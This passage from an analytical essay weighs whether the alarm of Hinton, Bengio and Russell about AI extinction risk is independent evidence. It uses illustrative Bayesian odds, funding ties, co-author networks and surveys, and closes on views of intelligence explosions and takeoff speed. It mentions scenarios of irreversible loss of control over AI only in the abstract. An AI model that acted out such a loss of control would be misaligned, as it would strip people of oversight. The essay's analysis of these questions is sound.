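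The true value lies between these figures, because experts who look at the same evidence still interpret it separately. For example, several radiologists might examine one scan. What the scan shows is six times as likely if the patient has a tumour as if they don't, but radiologists sometimes misread scans, so a single report of a tumour raises the odds only by a factor of three. If a second and a third radiologist agree, a misreading becomes less plausible, and the combined factor rises towards six. It can't go higher however many of them look, because they might all be reading a misleading scan correctly. With the same 10 per cent prior, agreement could bring the probability close to 40 per cent but not above it.

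Hinton and Bengio had evidence from their own research as well as from the language models. Bengio's research was on reasoning. A comment on *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* cites a 2023 interview in which Hinton traced his concern to his work on the forward-forward algorithm, a training method he had designed to resemble learning in the brain. He realised that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, was going to be better than anything modelled on the brain.

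The two men then shared their reasons. Bengio credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge for the argument that digital systems would automatically surpass people. Bengio had signed the pause letter two months earlier, so the talk can't have started his change of mind, but it may well have strengthened it.

Russell was worried by 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, which is a reason to count his report separately. If the reader does so and counts Hinton's and Bengio's reports together as one, the reader multiplies the odds by three twice, which brings them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent.

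But Russell had read the rationalists. His textbook cited Yudkowsky in 2010, and *Human Compatible* draws on Bostrom. The movement's arguments therefore influenced his views, although language models did not. His agreement is something like a mathematician's check of someone else's proof, which is evidence that the proof works but not a second discovery. The evidence is stronger because Russell is an expert and built his case without a doubtful step, the intelligence explosion.

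The calculation so far also leaves out experts who were not alarmed. Yann LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner, saw the same models and remained unconvinced. Richard Sutton, another Canadian pioneer of AI, told Brownell that he had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and still did "not see an argument". If an expert has a 60 per cent chance of being alarmed when the risk is real and a 20 per cent chance when it is not, the chances of not being alarmed are 40 and 80 per cent, so each unconvinced expert halves the odds that the risk is real. Adding LeCun and Sutton to three fully independent alarms lowers those odds from 27:9 to 6.75:9, and the probability from 75 to 43 per cent. Bengio would presumably agree that unconvinced experts should count, since in 2023 he recommended weighing all views consistent with facts and logic, including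 those one disagrees with.

All these numbers are illustrations, and they concern whether the risk is real. The same reports are much weaker evidence about how fast takeoff would be. Someone who is alarmed because human-level AI now seems 5 to 20 years away would probably be alarmed whether takeoff then lasted three weeks or ten years. The report is about equally likely in both cases, so it multiplies the reader's odds by about one. A reader who started by giving a three-week takeoff a 10 per cent chance would still give it about 10 per cent after a thousand such reports.

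### Citations, grants and co-authors

Public records show a good deal of contact between the outside researchers and the movement. In his 2023 account of how he changed his mind, Bengio names Russell's book and Hinton's talk but neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. Brownell asked him how rationalism, effective altruism and related philosophies had affected his views. In an emailed statement, Bengio did not directly answer, but he denied being an effective altruist or having any affiliation with the groups behind the two 2023 statements. Hinton did not respond to Brownell.

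Brownell presents Russell's book as a turning point in Bengio's awareness of existential risk, but it did not change his course at the time. So rationalist ideas may well have reached him through Russell without much effect until ChatGPT.

The largest financial tie is to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Russell already had smaller sums from the Future of Life Institute, the American defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, but Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding. Effective-altruist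 money therefore seems to have made the centre possible.

Russell had been warning about AI for nearly three years before the grant, so it did not cause his concern. Open Philanthropy gave that concern as a reason for the grant, calling him more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It gave a further $17,000 to pay a firm to publicise *Human Compatible*. Bengio read the book before it came out, so the publicity can't explain his interest in it.

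Bengio launched his non-profit, LawZero, in 2025, two years after he became alarmed. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and said it had raised more than $35 million in total. In a later press release, it also named Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as donors. LawZero has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany, which would make private donors a small part of its funding.

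Tallinn, a donor to Bengio's laboratory, has a role in the groups behind both of the 2023 statements. According to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, he co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre that Russell advised, and he sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had also both received money from Open Philanthropy, though the institute told Brownell that it had received none since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism.

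In both cases the belief came before the money, which counts against the idea that donors bought it. Money may have had more effect on how many other researchers share the concern, and on who gets heard. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, told Brownell that plentiful effective-altruist funding had probably influenced junior researchers' choice of field. If donors support academics who are already worried, the number of worried academics with students, centres and publicists will grow even if nobody learns anything new about the danger. This problem affects a long list of signatories more than the testimony of Russell, Hinton and Bengio.

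The signatories also influenced one another. In May 2023 Tegmark emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, to ask him to sign the one-sentence statement on extinction. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The Center for AI Safety says it meant the statement to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Some of those who signed had presumably held the view in private and now felt able to say so, while others may have deferred to famous names. We can't tell which from the list of signatories. Not everyone who was invited agreed to sign. Brena had signed the pause letter because he was worried about jobs and personal data, but he declined to sign the extinction statement because he felt "something was off". Bengio personally asked Sutton to sign the pause letter, and Sutton refused.

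Some of the same people reappear as co-authors. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell on the Berkeley grant, later wrote the *Science* paper with him, Hinton and Bengio. So did Sören Mindermann and David Krueger, whom Bengio had thanked in his 2023 account. Krueger took Hinton's online course on neural networks in 2012 and then went into AI, largely because he feared human extinction. He also worked with Severin Field on the interviews with 25 researchers.

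The surveys have similar links. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of AI authors, spent a semester working at MIRI in 2013, and her co-author Jan Brauner also co-wrote the *Science* paper. In 2024, Bengio cited the survey's median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm as an important signal, though not enough on its own to drive policy. Bengio's essay, the *Science* paper and the survey are therefore not three unconnected sources. These links don't make the survey wrong, since its answers came from thousands of other researchers.

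### Agreement on self-improvement

By September 2026, the outside researchers and the rationalist writers were closer on self-improvement too. That month, Hinton and Bengio published their joint paper on intelligence explosions. Bengio had reached much the same view by argument two years earlier, before most of the recent measurements of automated research existed, so those measurements can't be what persuaded him.

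For other researchers, shared evidence seems to have mattered more. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 12 of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the route to automated research expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the work of human researchers. When he asked what would show that recursive self-improvement was imminent, interviewees kept citing the same measure, METR's time horizon.

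The common trigger is therefore a problem again. In 2023 it was ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in 2026 it is METR's tests and a few companies' reports about their own research. If success on tidy software tasks is a poor guide to original research, everyone who relied on those tests will have made the same mistake. But this evidence is much more relevant to takeoff than a chatbot's fluency was, because it concerns the work that would have to speed up.

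The September paper was also a collaboration between the groups. Its authors included Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who had already modelled a software intelligence explosion, so Hinton's signature doesn't show that he would have come up with the scenario without them.

Paul Christiano's latest warning is about when the danger will arrive, and it doesn't show that he now expects a fast takeoff. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had argued since 2019 that people could lose control during a gradual takeoff, so he could have come to expect the danger sooner without changing his mind about the speed.

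Bengio also pictured self-improvement as the work of a workforce of AI researchers, whereas Yudkowsky pictured a program rewriting its own code. While Hinton and Bengio were moving towards the idea of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky was relying on it less in his argument.
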